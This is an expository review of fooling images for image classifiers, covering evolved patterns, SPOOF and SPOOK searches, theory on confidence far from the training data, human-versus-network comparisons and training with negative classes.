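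Structure in an image can also raise a classifier's confidence. Inception-v4 gave only low probabilities to its labels when the image was static, but for 7 of 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock it gave more than 50% to a single label, such as "coil", "ant" or "spider web". Nobody had searched for paintings that would have this effect.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer an explanation for the cases of low confidence. On eight datasets, they found that a network's outputs tend to drift towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training set, which is about 0.1% on ImageNet.

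Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the activations. Unfamiliar images produce patterns that the weights of later layers mostly don't pick up, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate. In the earlier classifier with two features, any image with the feature vector (0, 0) has logits equal to the biases, 0, 0 and 2, so it is classified as "car" with 78.7% confidence, whatever it shows. In the trained networks they examined, however, the combined effect of the biases was close to the label frequencies, which gives low confidence.

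Most of Kang and colleagues' test images were recognisable pictures, such as altered photographs and drawings, so their evidence about pure noise is weaker. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is a counterexample, because its confidence was 82.5% and the drift would have brought it to about 10%. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when the drift occurs, and they found that it doesn't occur with adversarial inputs.

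### Images evolved to fool a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced the term "fooling images". They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that AlexNet would label with high confidence:

1. The program stores the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.
2. It picks one of these images and changes it at random.
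3. It runs AlexNet on the changed image.
4. If the image scores higher for any label than the stored one, it replaces that image.

The search used two encodings, or ways of describing an image to the program. The direct encoding lists the value of every pixel. It starts from random noise and changes the values independently, so its images still look like static. The indirect encoding uses a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. A change to this network can affect the whole image, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. People had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, so the researchers had hoped for recognisable results.

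The indirect encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the labels, although people could not recognise most of the images. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs was similar, at 86.7%, for those it classified correctly, but only 60.3% for all of them. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59%, despite running for four times as many generations, but for 45 labels it still produced static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

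The evolved patterns often contained features typical of their class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" image had starfish orange and water blue. The search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a complete object. Many patterns repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

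To see whether different networks share these weaknesses, the researchers showed each network the patterns evolved for another. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the patterns. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on 20.7% of the patterns evolved for GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Two networks choosing among 1,000 labels at random would agree 0.1% of the time, so the networks have some of these weaknesses in common. But both copies of AlexNet gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the patterns.

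### Why cats and dogs were harder to fool

The evolved patterns did worst on the dog and cat labels. ImageNet has many more labels for these animals than for most other things, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest two ways this could have affected the result.

One possible explanation is that the network is trained on more pictures of cats and dogs in total, so it uses more units for them and overfits less, meaning it learns fewer accidental details of the training images. If this is correct, larger training sets should make networks harder to fool.

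The other explanation is competition between similar labels. To get high confidence for "tabby", an image must raise the "tabby" logit without also raising the logits for "tiger cat", "Egyptian cat" and the rest. If a pattern raises all five domestic cat logits equally, none of the five labels can get more than 20%, even if their total is close to 100%. In that case, low confidence would not mean the network is good at recognising when no cat is present. Adding up the five probabilities would help distinguish between the two explanations, though both could be true.

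### A few pixels on a black canvas

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) used a much simpler search. It starts with a black image and a target label. At each step, it picks one colour channel of one pixel at random, gives it a random value, and keeps the change only if the target's probability rises. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights, and makes up to 50,000 tries per label.

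They also repeated Nguyen and colleagues' searches on newer networks, using the original number of tries and then 50,000 tries per label. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 labels.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, original length | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Evolved patterns, longer search | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
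| Evolved static, original length | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Evolved static, longer search | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

In 2014, static that AlexNet would classify with high confidence seemed hard to evolve because the original search stopped too early. The longer search raised AlexNet's median confidence in the static from 25.9% to 99.9%.

SPOOF changed only about 1.3% of the pixels for ResNet-50 and 3.6% for the vision transformer. Carter and colleagues had also found that a few scattered pixels can be enough for a high-confidence classification, but they took those pixels from real photographs, while SPOOF's come only from its search.

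ResNet-50's mean confidence was 79.5%, well below its median of 98.0%, so the search did poorly on a minority of labels. The vision transformer's mean was 99.4%, and the search succeeded for all 1,000 labels, including the five for domestic cats. Having many similar labels therefore doesn't protect a network against a persistent search. Retraining with fooling images as an extra class did not reliably stop SPOOF either.

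Starting from a white canvas worked nearly as well as starting from a black one, but took somewhat longer. Starting from random pixels was hardest, especially with ResNet-50, though the vision transformer was still easy to fool.

### Nearly blank images that match a caption

A similar method, SPOOK, works on models that compare images with text. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tests it mainly on CLIP. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. To use CLIP as a classifier, a programmer writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a tabby", and picks the label whose caption scores highest.

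SPOOK starts from a white canvas and keeps any random change that improves the match with a chosen caption. After 50,000 tries, it had changed about 440 of the image's 150,528 color values on average, or 0.29%. SPOOK did this for all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

| Image | Average similarity to the target caption | Target caption is the best match of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of the class | 0.267 | — |
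| White canvas, unchanged | 0.176 | — |
| White canvas, same number of random changes | 0.138 | 0.1% |
| SPOOK from a white canvas | 0.331 | 94.1% |
| SPOOK from a black canvas | 0.260 | 35.3% |
| SPOOK from random noise | 0.165 | 0.1% |

The nearly blank images scored higher as matches for their captions than real photographs did. Random changes to the same number of values did no better than chance, so specks on a white background don't have this effect by themselves. The comparison with photographs is somewhat unfair, because nobody had adjusted the photographs to raise their scores, but it shows that a high score is poor evidence that an image contains what its caption describes.

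The researchers also added the 1,000 nearly blank images to ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and used the captions as search queries. For 32.1% of the captions, the top result was the nearly blank image made for that caption.

Small changes usually stop these images from working. In a test on 64 labels, saving them as JPEG files at a quality setting of 75 cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%, and trimming the edges cut it to 4.7%. When images made for one version of CLIP were tested on another that divides pictures into larger patches, the target caption was the best match for only 1.1% of them. The evolved patterns of 2014 worked on other networks far more often, perhaps because they contained larger pieces of what each class looks like.

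A model that answers in words may detect that an image has no useful content. In one example, a medical version of CLIP ranked a nearly blank image above 500 real chest X-rays as a match for a patient's report. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts pictures, whether the image was a lung X-ray, it described the image as black, with no diagnostic content.

### Training leaves most of pixel space unconstrained

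One cause of these errors is the question that a discriminative model answers. For a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog", the probability of "cat" is

$$p(\text{cat} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{cat})\,p(\text{cat})}{p(x \mid \text{cat})\,p(\text{cat}) + p(x \mid \text{dog})\,p(\text{dog})}$$

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a certain noise image almost never occurs as a photograph of either, but is 1,000 times more likely as a photograph of a cat than of a dog. The image's extreme rarity cancels out of the formula, which gives "cat" a probability of 99.9%. This is the correct answer if the image must show one of the two animals.

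A real network doesn't even learn these tiny probabilities, because its training set contains no noise. Hechtlinger and colleagues write that a classifier may assign most of the space to a handful of classes "almost arbitrarily". In their example, two standard methods trained on measurements of three species of iris drew similar boundaries among the flowers in the data. Far from the data, both methods were nearly certain of their answers, but one assigned almost everything to a single species, while the other created an endless strip for one species between the other two.

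Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggested that a search can find images deep inside the region a classifier assigns to a class, far from any training image. They suggested that a model of p(x), the probability of an image, might help to recognise them.

The lack of training data on noise explains why training doesn't force the network to be uncertain about it, but not why the network is so often confident. It could just as well give every label the same probability.

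### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blame the nearly linear way in which networks combine their inputs. If someone changes the image **x** by a small amount **η**, the total of a unit with weights **w** becomes

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\eta}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\eta}$$

The small change that raises the total most adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total rises by εmn.

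Suppose the unit has 150,528 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel value by one step out of 255 in the right direction raises the total by 5.9. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by only about 0.015. A search for the right directions can therefore change the total far more than random noise of the same strength.

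The same arithmetic may explain why so few pixels can be enough. In this unit, raising 1,000 well-chosen values by 0.5 each adds 5 to the total while changing less than 1% of the image. SPOOF finds such values by trial and error.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close to linear. If so, changing random noise by a single step in the direction that raises a chosen label's probability should often be enough to make a network assign that label. When they tested this on CIFAR-10, one step gave the chosen label at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten labels. The rate ranged from 24.7% for "airplane" to 100% for "frog" and "truck".

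They also compared two simple models without hidden layers. Softmax regression, which is linear apart from the final formula, made errors on 59.8% of digit-sized noise images, so a model doesn't have to be deep to have this problem. A radial basis function (RBF) network made no errors. It measures how close an input is to a set of reference points, and its scores fall towards zero as the distance grows. But RBF networks generalise poorly to new images, and the researchers could not train deep versions that were both accurate and resistant.

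Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, repeat Tanay and Griffin's objection that a unit's total for an ordinary image also grows with the number of inputs, so a small change need not matter more relative to that total. Galloway and colleagues conclude that linearity is not enough to cause adversarial examples, and put more blame on flexible networks trained on too few images.

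The objection is weaker for fooling images, because a search can change pixels by any amount. Galloway and colleagues themselves started from faint noise and followed the gradient for 100 steps. The resulting images were classified with 100% confidence for every digit and every CIFAR-10 label, including by adversarially trained networks.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks, whose units replace negative totals with zero, must become extremely confident far from the data. The theorem holds for networks with the usual layers of a convolutional network, as long as each layer computes a function made of linear pieces.

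Take almost any image **x** and multiply all its pixel values by a number a. The theorem says that as a grows, the confidence for some label approaches 100%. The proof has five steps:

1. A ReLU unit either passes on its total or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.
2. The network has a finite number of units, so there are finitely many combinations of active and inactive units. These divide pixel space into finitely many regions with flat sides. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.
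3. As a grows, the image moves along a straight line away from the all-zero image. It can't leave a convex region and return to it later, so it eventually enters a last region and stays there.
4. In that region, the logit for label k is a(**v**ₖ · **x**) + cₖ, where **v**ₖ and cₖ are fixed. Plotted against a, it is a straight line.
5. The label with the steepest line ends up with the largest logit. Its lead over every other label grows without limit, so softmax pushes its probability towards 1.

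The argument fails if two labels tie for the steepest line. They tie only if their weights are identical in the last region or if **x** belongs to a negligibly small set of images. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights very unlikely in a normally trained network.

Suppose a classifier has only the labels "cat" and "dog", and the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit is 0.5a − 1 in the last region.

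| a | "cat" logit minus "dog" logit | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 20 | 9 | 99.99% |

Increasing a makes the image's values larger but doesn't make the image more cat-like. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF network's probabilities approach an even split far from the training data.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1. If a noise image already contains values close to 1, doubling them gives numbers an ordinary image file can't store. The last region may lie entirely outside the range of real images.

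Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether the same construction works within the limits. They multiplied random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then cut every value above 1 back to 1. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median multiplier was 8.1. After the cut, that network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images. That share was at least 98.7% for the networks trained on the other three collections.

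These images are valid, and many are nearly blank. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a multiplier of 8.1 pushes about 88% of them to the maximum. About two thirds of the pixels then have all three color values at the maximum, which makes them pure white. The experiment involved searching for a multiplier but not for a particular label, and the classifier still gave confident answers.

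The theorem doesn't cover some newer networks. Many of these contain a layer norm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so larger pixel values don't necessarily produce ever larger logits. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough to keep a network's outputs stable far from the training data. But stable outputs can still be confident. Vision transformers normally use layer norms, yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks for SPOOF to fool.

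### Why a search succeeds where random noise fails

Inception-v4 classified random noise with low confidence, but searches on other ImageNet networks found unrecognisable images that those networks classified with nearly 100% confidence. The shape of the regions of image space where a network is highly confident can explain both results.

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured these regions in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space of CIFAR-10. They started from a training image outside a target class and searched for an image that the network would assign to that class, changing the original only along a few randomly chosen directions. They then increased the number of directions until the search reliably reached 50% confidence in the target class.

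Fewer than 72 directions were enough for every class, including "cat". For comparison, in ordinary three-dimensional space a random line almost always meets a plane, which has two dimensions, but almost always misses another line. In general, two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space. By this reasoning, each high-confidence region has an effective dimension above 3,000.

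Confident "cat" images can be rare among random noise images and still be easy to find by searching. The region they occupy can have nearly as many dimensions as the space of all images, yet fill very little of it. Similarly, a point chosen at random will almost never land on a thin sheet, but a search along a line will usually find it.

Hein and colleagues also found that networks can be confident about images close to ordinary noise. They adjusted each value in their smoothed noise images by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible in any label. The results still looked like noise, but average confidence rose from 46.3% to 100% for the digit network and from 82.5% to 100% for the CIFAR-10 network.

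## Comparing people and classifiers on images that look like noise

Fooling images, which researchers often describe as meaningless to people, may only be unfamiliar. If people can see what prompts the classifier's label once they know what to look for, the classifier may have learned roughly the human concept of a cat but make different errors. Otherwise, it may have learned a different concept.

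### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments with about 200 people in each, except for one with 400. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and sometimes gave surprising answers. In most of the experiments, participants guessed the machine's answer.

The simplest experiment used 48 of the evolved patterns that fool AlexNet. People saw one pattern at a time and chose between AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 patterns.

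People might have relied on something as simple as colour. For example, an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, even if nobody would take it for a bagel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the blob. People still tended to prefer AlexNet's first choice for 71% of the patterns.

In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels at once. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. Agreement was similar when the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

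Another experiment used eight images of evolved static. People saw all eight together, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static that matched best. For every image, they chose correctly more often than the 12.5% expected by chance, and they improved with practice. Zhou and Firestone point out that a close look at the static often reveals a small "object" near the middle.

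The remaining experiments used adversarial examples, including altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with altered surfaces. People did better than chance on these too.

### How much people and networks agree

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that these results overstate the agreement between people and the machine. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people did better than chance. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average, so they counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. By this measure, 45% of people choosing labels at random would agree with the machine.

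Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead. The last column of the table roughly corrects for lucky guesses by assuming that people either know the machine's label or guess at random. If a is the average agreement and g is the chance rate, the share of labels they know is (a − g)/(1 − g).

| Images | Choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
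|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Evolved patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Evolved static | 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
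| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

The 335 people who chose from 48 labels each matched AlexNet on fewer than half of the patterns. A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement, such as one that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" and that looks like a chainlink fence. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns.

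Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, people labeled ten of the evolved patterns by choosing between the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared a visible feature with the pattern, they picked it 28.5% of the time, barely above the chance rate of 25%. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network labeled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network's confidence in its label was over 99%, even with all 1,000 labels available.

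The choice of image affected the results just as much. From five evolved patterns for each label, one group of people picked the one that looked most like the object and the one that looked least like it. A second group then matched the most object-like patterns to their labels well above chance, while a third group scored below chance on the least object-like ones.

How well people do on static depends on the search method used to make the images. Dujmović and colleagues made static by following the gradients of AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people did no better than chance on any of the images. Zhou and Firestone used evolved static, which may have been easier because of the small objects near the middle.

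### What a forced choice can show

Agreement above chance shows that people can link something in an image to the label, but not that they see the object. In the "volcano" example, an orange glow is enough to rule out most random labels, but not to choose between a volcano and a lighter. If people were shown a photograph of a volcano, they would presumably choose "volcano" whatever the alternatives were.

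A forced choice also puts people in the same position as a softmax classifier, because neither can answer "none of these". Zhou and Firestone acknowledge this, and they distinguish between looking like something and appearing to actually be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Their experiments measure only the first kind of judgment, which is also the only kind an ordinary classifier can express.

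Chance-level agreement is also hard to interpret. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss some patterns because of the limits of their eyes, not because they have a different concept. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this can't be the main explanation, because the same search produced some patterns that people could match and others that they couldn't. They add that some attacks fool networks with changes that people easily see, such as a new colour or pose.

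### Working back from noise to a template

Reverse correlation avoids having to choose fooling images. It uses random noise to estimate what an observer, either a person or a network, is looking for:

1. Generate a large number of random noise images.
2. Show each one to the observer and record whether the answer is "cat".
3. Average the images that got the answer "cat", pixel by pixel.
4. Average the other images and subtract the result.
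5. View the difference as a picture. It is bright where brightness made "cat" more likely, and dark where darkness did.

The resulting picture, called a classification image, approximates the observer's template. Suppose each image has three pixels, each either white (+1) or black (−1), and the observer's template is (1, 1, −1). The observer multiplies each pixel by its template value, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive.

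| Image | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 3 | cat |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | cat |
| (1, −1, −1) | 1 | cat |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 1 | cat |

The other four possible images are the opposites of these, and the observer answers "not cat" to them. The average "cat" image is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and the average "not cat" image is (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (1, 1, −1), which is exactly the observer's template.

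The method can fail if the observer doesn't simply add up pixels. Suppose an observer answers "cat" whenever two pixels, each either 1 or −1, match. The "cat" images are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average to zero, so the classification image is blank even though the observer follows a definite rule. Researchers can look for such rules by analysing pairs or larger groups of pixels, but Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, consider this impractical for realistic objects because there are too many combinations and white noise almost never contains the features of natural images.

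### People who see letters in static

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, used this method to study how people see things that aren't there. They showed people white noise and asked them to look for the letter S. According to Schyns and colleagues, the researchers told the observers that half of the images contained the letter, when none did. The observers firmly believed that they saw it, and the researchers used their answers to reconstruct the S the observers had in mind. In a second experiment, people saw smiles in noise on a face without a mouth.

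Schyns and colleagues explain that people compare the noise with the image they expect, and even a slight resemblance makes them more likely to answer "yes". A classifier can label noise "cat" for much the same reason, because some noise happens to fit its weights slightly better than other noise.

Expectation strongly affects what people see in these experiments. *Illusory face detection in pure noise images* describes a training period meant to make people more likely to detect faces in noise. In work summarised by *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, an oval outline of a head led people to see faces in simple arrangements that resembled eyes, a nose and a mouth.

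In *Superstitious Perception* (2019), Laflamme and Enns asked both people and a convolutional network to find a target in white noise. They told some people to search actively and others to let the target come to them. The passive group tended to report the target when the noise happened to resemble it. The active group's reports were unrelated to the resemblance, so these people may have relied on their expectations and ignored the noise. The network's answers were closer to those of the passive group.

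Calling noise a cat is therefore not enough to show that a network's concept of a cat differs from people's. An ordinary classifier resembles a person who believes that every image shows something on the list, but people can drop this belief when they learn that the images are only static.

In *Faces in Places* (2011), 't Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser found that people and programs can also make similar errors on ordinary scenes. They collected parts of film scenes that a face detector had wrongly marked as faces. When people saw pictures for only 20 milliseconds, they mistook these parts for faces more often than parts the detector had rejected.

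### Templates from networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied reverse correlation to classifiers. They gave a million white noise images to a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, then averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits. Borji and Lin suggest that such networks may extract features in a similar way to human vision.

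Their other results make this less convincing. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, classified 92.5% of real digits correctly, but its averages didn't look like digits. An average can be a useful template even if it doesn't look like anything to a person. When Borji and Lin used the averages as templates to sort real digits, those from logistic regression were right 47.6% of the time and those from the convolutional network only 25.8%.

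For CIFAR-10, the noise averages didn't resemble their classes. This doesn't show that the network has a strange concept of a cat, because cats appear in many positions and no single template fits them well. Even the averages of the real training photographs classified only 28.7% of test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the noise averages.

For many ImageNet labels, there were no noise images to average. Borji and Lin used a million noise images with some added structure. ResNet-152 never gave 564 of the 1,000 labels to any of them, and GoogLeNet gave them all the same label. The images were 32 pixels wide, much smaller than those the networks were trained on, so larger noise images might give different results.

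### Images that a network treats as the same

Model metamers test a network's internal states as well as its labels. A metamer is an image that differs physically from another but produces the same response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

1. They ran a natural image through a network and recorded the activations at one stage.
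2. They started a new image from white noise.
3. They changed its pixels step by step to bring its activations at that stage closer to the recorded ones.
4. They kept the result only if the activations matched far better than those of two random images and the network gave both images the same label.

In the earlier classifier with two features, the cat photograph has the feature vector (3, 1). Any other image with that feature vector is its metamer and also gets "cat" with 94.6% confidence, because everything the network computes after that stage is the same for both images.

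Metamers are bound to exist when an image has many more pixel values than the network has features. If a network reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features, matching all the features still leaves roughly 148,000 dimensions in which the image can vary. A good model of human vision would discard only differences that leave the object recognisable to people.

Feather and colleagues showed people the metamers and asked them to choose among 16 categories. People recognised most metamers from early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and training to reduce texture bias didn't make the metamers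 easier to recognise.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit.

The test can show that a network doesn't recognise objects as people do, but passing it proves little. A program that copied every pixel unchanged would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. Each person might also have metamers that look like noise to everyone else. Feather and colleagues can't rule this out, but they note that changes to training and design made the networks' metamers more recognisable, so unrecognisable metamers are not inevitable.

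Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured human metamers more directly. They gradually changed a photograph in directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested when people could no longer tell it from the original. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its later ones, so Kamao and colleagues conclude that its early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because *MAME* tests whether two images look the same to people, not whether people recognise what the images show.

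### Images that make two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared models by searching for images that they classify differently. Suppose model A should see a cat and model B a horse. The search starts from noise and tries to raise the score

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(\text{cat}),\; 1 - p_A(\text{horse}),\; p_B(\text{horse}),\; 1 - p_B(\text{cat})\,\}$$

If model A gives "cat" 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, while model B gives "horse" 0.8 and "cat" 0.15, the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, and the score is the lowest of these, 0.8. The researchers counted an image as controversial if it scored at least 0.75. A person can't agree with both models about such an image, so the person's answer is evidence against at least one of them.

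The test also let people reject every label, because they rated how likely each one was and the ratings didn't have to add up to 100%. The models could too, because the researchers gave them a separate yes-or-no output for each label.

When both models were ordinary discriminative networks, people usually saw neither target in the images. One digit network labeled such images as digits even though its training had included images that weren't digits. A generative model predicted people's ratings best for digits, and a partly generative model did best for CIFAR-10. In one example, people saw a horse and the partly generative model labeled the image a horse, but an ordinary network labeled it a cat. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

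How the models ranked depended on the images. A discriminative network best predicted people's ratings of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. On the controversial images alone, the partly generative model did not predict ratings significantly better than adversarially trained networks.

### Different concepts or different errors

Comparing several networks helps to separate the two explanations. If the networks share the human concept of a cat but each makes its own errors, the others should not label one network's strange "cats" as cats. If training gives them all the same non-human concept, they should agree on the label "cat" even for images that people say are not cats.

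The metamers mostly fit the first pattern. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across many networks, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between networks and people comes from quirks of individual networks.

Networks also share some errors. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images on which ten networks largely agreed. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels shared visible features with the image. Because the researchers selected images for agreement, the result shows that shared errors exist but not how common they are.

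*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tests this more directly by matching the activations of several networks at once. Late-stage metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but those made to match several convolutional networks could look natural and recognisable. This suggests that what the networks share is closer to human recognition than any one network is. However, matching several networks also fixes more features of the image, so the image can differ less from the original photograph.

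Of these methods, comparing metamers across people and several networks comes closest to showing whether a network has a different concept of a cat from people or just makes different errors. Forced choices can't show this, because a shared colour can lead people and the network to the same answer in either case. Controversial images show which model is closer to people, but when people reject both models' labels, the models could have either problem. Even the metamer test measures only which images a network treats as cats, not what its "cat" state means.

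## Training a classifier to answer "none of these"

An ordinary classifier can't reject every label, and every image it trains on belongs to one of them. Engineers can change this by adding negatives, which are training images that belong to none of the labels. For a cat classifier, these might be static, blank images or photographs of bicycles. If the negatives include noise, the target "cat or random noise" no longer gives as low a loss as "cat", so training favours "cat".

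### An extra class or an even spread

*Universum Prescription* (2015) describes two ways to train on negatives. The first adds an extra "dustbin" class and trains the network to give negatives that label. The second, a uniform target, keeps the original K labels and trains the network to give each of them a probability of 1/K on every negative.

In the first worked example, random noise had logits of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, so the classifier labelled it "cat" with 46.1% confidence. If an extra class has a logit of 4 for the same image, that class gets 93.9% and "cat" falls to 2.8%. For a fooling image to reach 99% for "cat", the extra class's logit would have to be at least 4.6 below the "cat" logit.

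With a uniform target, the loss has two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy on labelled photographs x. The second averages the same penalty over all the labels for each negative x′, and λ sets how much the negatives count. With three labels, the penalty for a negative is lowest, at 1.10, when the network gives each label a probability of one third. The penalty is 1.14 for the noise image, but would be 2.72 if the network gave the noise the same probabilities as the cat photograph. Even a perfectly trained network has to output some label, so the engineer must choose a confidence below which to reject the image.

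*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) works out what an ideal network would output in each case. Let q be the probability that an image comes from the labelled photographs rather than the negatives, and let p be the probability that its label is "cat" if it does.

| | Probability of "cat" | Probability of the extra class |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | qp | 1 − q |
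| Uniform target | qp + (1 − q)/K | — |

If q is 20%, p is 90% and there are three labels, the network with an extra class gives "cat" 18% and the extra class 80%. The network with a uniform target gives "cat" 44.7%. In principle, the extra class separates ambiguous photographs from likely negatives, which the uniform target mixes together. A photograph that could be a tabby or a tiger cat lowers the top probability in both networks, but only a likely negative raises the probability of the extra class.

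This advantage has not shown up in experiments. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) reported that losses that spread the probabilities on negatives handled unknown images significantly better than earlier approaches. One of these losses also changes the length of the feature vectors to separate known from unknown images. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) also found that an extra class worked less well. But several such methods performed similarly when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in exactly the same way. The choice of negatives may therefore matter more than the choice between the two forms.

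### Fooling images as negatives

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an extra class would stop their evolutionary search. They evolved patterns that fooled a network, added them to the training set as a class of "fooling images", trained a new network on the enlarged set, and ran the search again on that network.

For ImageNet, the researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class. The network's median confidence in the images the search found fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. Without the extra weight on fooling images, retraining didn't prevent fooling.

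The same method failed for handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 patterns in the first round and 1,000 more in each later round, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence fell to 72.5% for the fourth network but rose again to 99.15% for the fifteenth. The researchers suspect that a network can tell the evolved patterns from photographs more easily than from digits.

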